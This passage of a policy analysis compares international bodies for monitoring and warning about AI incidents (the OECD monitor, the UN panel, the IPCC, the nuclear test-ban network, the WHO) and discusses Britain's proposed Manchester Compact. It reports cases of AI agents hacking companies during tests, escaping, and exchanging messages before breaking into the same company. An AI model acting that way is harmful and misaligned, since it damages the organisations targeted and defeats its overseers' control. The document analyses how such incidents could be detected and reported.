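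The OECD's monitor relies on news reports, so it can't record an incident before the press does, and it misses those the press never covers. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google told the public almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Until then the OECD's software would have had nothing to find. The count of incidents can also rise because journalists have become more interested, as they surely did after July 2026. The monitor is useful for seeing which kinds of harm are common, but it would be a poor basis for judging whether a rare and serious kind is becoming more frequent.

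### Proposals for a global observatory

In 2023, Geoff Mulgan, Thomas Malone and colleagues proposed a Global AI Observatory through the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute. They thought governments needed shared facts about AI before they could agree on rules for it. Others have since built parts of the proposed observatory.

| Part of the proposal | What exists in December 2026 | What is missing |
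|---|---|---|
| A standard database of incidents | The OECD's monitor and some private databases | Confidential reports from companies in different countries |
| A register of the most important AI systems | Separate national and regional efforts | A worldwide register |
| Basic facts on spending, computing power and use | Estimates by research groups such as Epoch AI and Stanford's AI Index | Figures that companies have to supply |
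| Working groups on AI's effects | The UN panel's members and their working groups | Permanent staff |
| An annual report | The UN panel's report and the International AI Safety Report | Little |

The annual report was the easiest part to create, and there are now two such reports. The confidential database would help more with warning, because rare events are hard to interpret from only a few cases.

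Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 20 countries normally averages one serious escape of an AI agent every two years, and that the rate then doubles everywhere. A country that tracks only its own cases might raise an alarm when it sees three or more in a year. It would raise a false alarm in 1.4% of normal years, and would detect the doubling in any given year only 8% of the time. If the countries pooled their reports, they would expect 10 cases in a normal year and 20 after the change. An alarm at 18 or more cases would have the same false alarm rate, but would detect the doubling in any given year 70% of the time.

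The calculation assumes that the countries count the same things and report all of them, but neither is true today. The OECD's common form helps make the counts consistent. Complete reporting requires laws like those of California and the EU, but with lower thresholds and permission to send reports abroad.

Staff would be the other main need. An international body can start with very little, as the UN panel did. The General Assembly told the secretary-general to support it from existing resources and encouraged voluntary donations. The panel's preliminary report acknowledges contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and names three people who helped with editing and drafting. That is enough for a yearly report by unpaid experts, but an observatory would need full-time staff to compare new cases with old ones. If 30 analysts cost $250,000 each a year, including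 computers and offices, the observatory would need $7.5 million a year, less than the United States spends on its small testing centre. Several governments could share this cost, and a fixed contribution from each would be safer than donations because no single donor could then close the observatory.

### What the climate panel, the test-ban network and the WHO can teach

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual model for AI assessment. Governments help choose its questions, scientists assess the evidence, and governments then approve the summary. A government that has approved a summary finds it hard to dismiss the science later, which gives the IPCC unusual authority. But the process is slow. Tony Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the climate panel's cycle at six to seven years and the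 biodiversity panel's at three.

AI advances too fast for a panel that works at the IPCC's pace. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At the slower rate, that length would grow a little over threefold in one year and more than a thousandfold in six. The UN panel reports yearly and does not need governments' approval, which makes it faster than the IPCC but somewhat less authoritative. That seems the right choice for AI, though governments will find its reports easier to ignore.

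The network that detects nuclear tests is a better model for monitoring. It has more than 300 stations around the world, which record shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles. A centre in Vienna sends the raw data and its own analysis to member states, which decide whether a nuclear test took place. When North Korea tested a bomb in February 2013, member states had the first data in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test. The network operates even though the treaty that provides for it has never come into force.

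Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of miles away, but the evidence that an AI agent has escaped is in a company's logs. An AI monitoring network would therefore depend on companies or governments to supply the data, and some logs would be dangerous to share because they would show readers how to carry out an attack.

But the same division of labour could work well for AI. States that judge the raw data separately are less likely to make the same mistake than states that all rely on one official conclusion. The arrangement might also suit the United States, which objects to giving an international body authority over AI, because a network that only passes on data would have no such authority.

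The World Health Organization (WHO) comes closest to being a body that issues warnings. Under rules adopted in 2005, a country must notify it within 24 hours of finding that an outbreak could be an international emergency. The director-general can declare such an emergency after consulting an expert committee. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports, such as news stories, and ask the country concerned to confirm or deny them.

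The WHO's record of warning about outbreaks is mixed. It learned of the new pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, after its committee had split on the question the week before. In 2014 it declared an emergency over Ebola more than four months after the disease was confirmed in Guinea. The WHO can ask for information but cannot inspect a country that refuses. Countries also have a reason to keep quiet. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other governments banned flights from the region within days. An AI company that could be sued after reporting an incident has a similar reason to keep quiet.

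A power like the WHO's to ask for confirmation would be valuable for AI. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, an international body with this power could have asked every large AI developer to check whether its agents were responsible and to answer within 24 hours. OpenAI might then have found the connection on 17 July instead of 20 July. That would have been too late to prevent the attack, but Anthropic and Meta would have had a reason to search their records sooner. A developer that gave a false answer would also have had to explain it later.

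| Body | Main function | Source of its evidence | Usual speed | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel on AI | Assessment | Published research and disclosures | A year, or about two months for its first brief | Nobody |
| International AI Safety Report | Assessment | Published research | About a year, with shorter updates | Nobody |
| OECD incidents monitor | Monitoring | News articles | As fast as the news | Nobody |
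| IPCC | Assessment | Published research | Six to seven years | Nobody, though governments approve the summary |
| Test-ban network | Monitoring | Its own stations | Hours | Each state judges for itself |
| WHO | Warning | National reports, with some unofficial ones | Days to months | Member states, though the WHO cannot force them |

### Objections to the UN panel

The United States opposed the panel's appointment. An American diplomat told the General Assembly that "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection was not transparent. The first complaint seems overstated, because the panel has no authority over AI. Its members, two of whom are American and two Chinese, promise not to take instructions from governments, and the UN does not review its findings. The complaint about selection is stronger.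 The resolution requires published criteria, but nobody has to explain why any of the 2,600 candidates was chosen or rejected.

The objection matters whatever its merits, because most of the leading companies are American and the US government is unlikely to press them to help a panel it distrusts.

Oweke raises the opposite worry about influence. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, and he doubts that the panel can be fully independent of the industry. He also points out that the resolution leaves out rules of procedure because governments could not agree on them. Oweke negotiated over AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries that wanted a larger role for governments, so he may be more inclined than others to see this as a gap. But written rules on how the panel picks its subjects would help it respond to critics of every kind.

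Consensus can make a report slow or vague, as it did for the wartime Joint Intelligence Committee. The UN panel has avoided the worst of this because its members need only agree broadly and its mandate includes recording disagreements. Even so, readers learn little about what to do from being told that some experts find human extinction plausible and others think it highly unlikely. The panel could be more useful, without recommending anything, if it published a list of indicators, said which had appeared, and updated the list every few months.

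The lack of company data is the most serious weakness, and nobody has a good answer to it yet. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the European Commission's AI Office, which used its legal powers to open an investigation after finding the disclosure insufficient. The UN panel has no such powers and could only have used what it was given. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that even the EU's rules do not require an independent outside investigation. The most realistic improvement is probably for governments with access to company data to share their findings with the panel, with trade secrets removed.

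Another criticism is that the panel hides human responsibility. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares the panel's definition of AI with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives". The EU's AI Act describes a system "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The UN panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither designers nor objectives. Salvaggio expects governments to copy this definition into policies that overlook the people who build AI.

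The panel has a partial defence. Salvaggio himself quotes a passage from the same report that blames harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions". The OECD had already dropped "human-defined" in 2023, and a law can define AI in one article and give its developers duties in another. But the criticism matters in practice, because a warning has to reach the people who switched off a model's safeguards or could have stopped the test. If an incident form covers only what the model did, investigators may never record who those people were.

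Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, similarly criticize the brief, arguing that OpenAI's agents did what OpenAI had built them to do and that the panel treated careless engineering as mysterious machine behavior. They favor relying more on legal liability for companies. They also object to reading motives into agents' text, as when the panel wrote that some agents had willingly made a "sacrifice" for the group.

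The panel's press release also addresses the company's part, calling neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson". Liability would give companies a good reason to be careful, but a lawsuit comes after the damage, and officials in another country would not learn from it how the next model might behave. The point about motives is a useful caution for anyone who writes warnings. Analysts do not need to know whether an agent meant to cooperate with others, only that agents in separate tests exchanged messages and then broke into the same company, which they can learn from the logs.

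### Britain's Manchester Compact

In 2027, Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" for AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

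Burnham made his announcement after the AI Security Institute briefed him on the growing risks, a kind of warning that the international bodies cannot yet give. He asked the institute to publish its letter. He had also questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He then offered the institute's help to other countries and said the institute would publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The latest budget put another £500 million into a group of projects that includes testing advanced AI, but part of the money will go to schools, hospitals, councils and cyber defences.

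Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. American support is doubtful, given what US diplomats said about the UN panel, but a compact among governments might be easier to accept because it would not create a new authority. Britain has decided to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Until there is such an agreement or law, the institute's access to unreleased models will stay voluntary.

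The second aim, on reporting incidents, would improve warning the most, but Burnham has not said who would receive the reports. The G20 has no permanent staff, and its presidency rotates every year. A cheap first step would be to copy the health rules, which require every country to name an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. If each G20 member named one for AI, a company whose agent had broken into a foreign government's computers would at least know which office to call.
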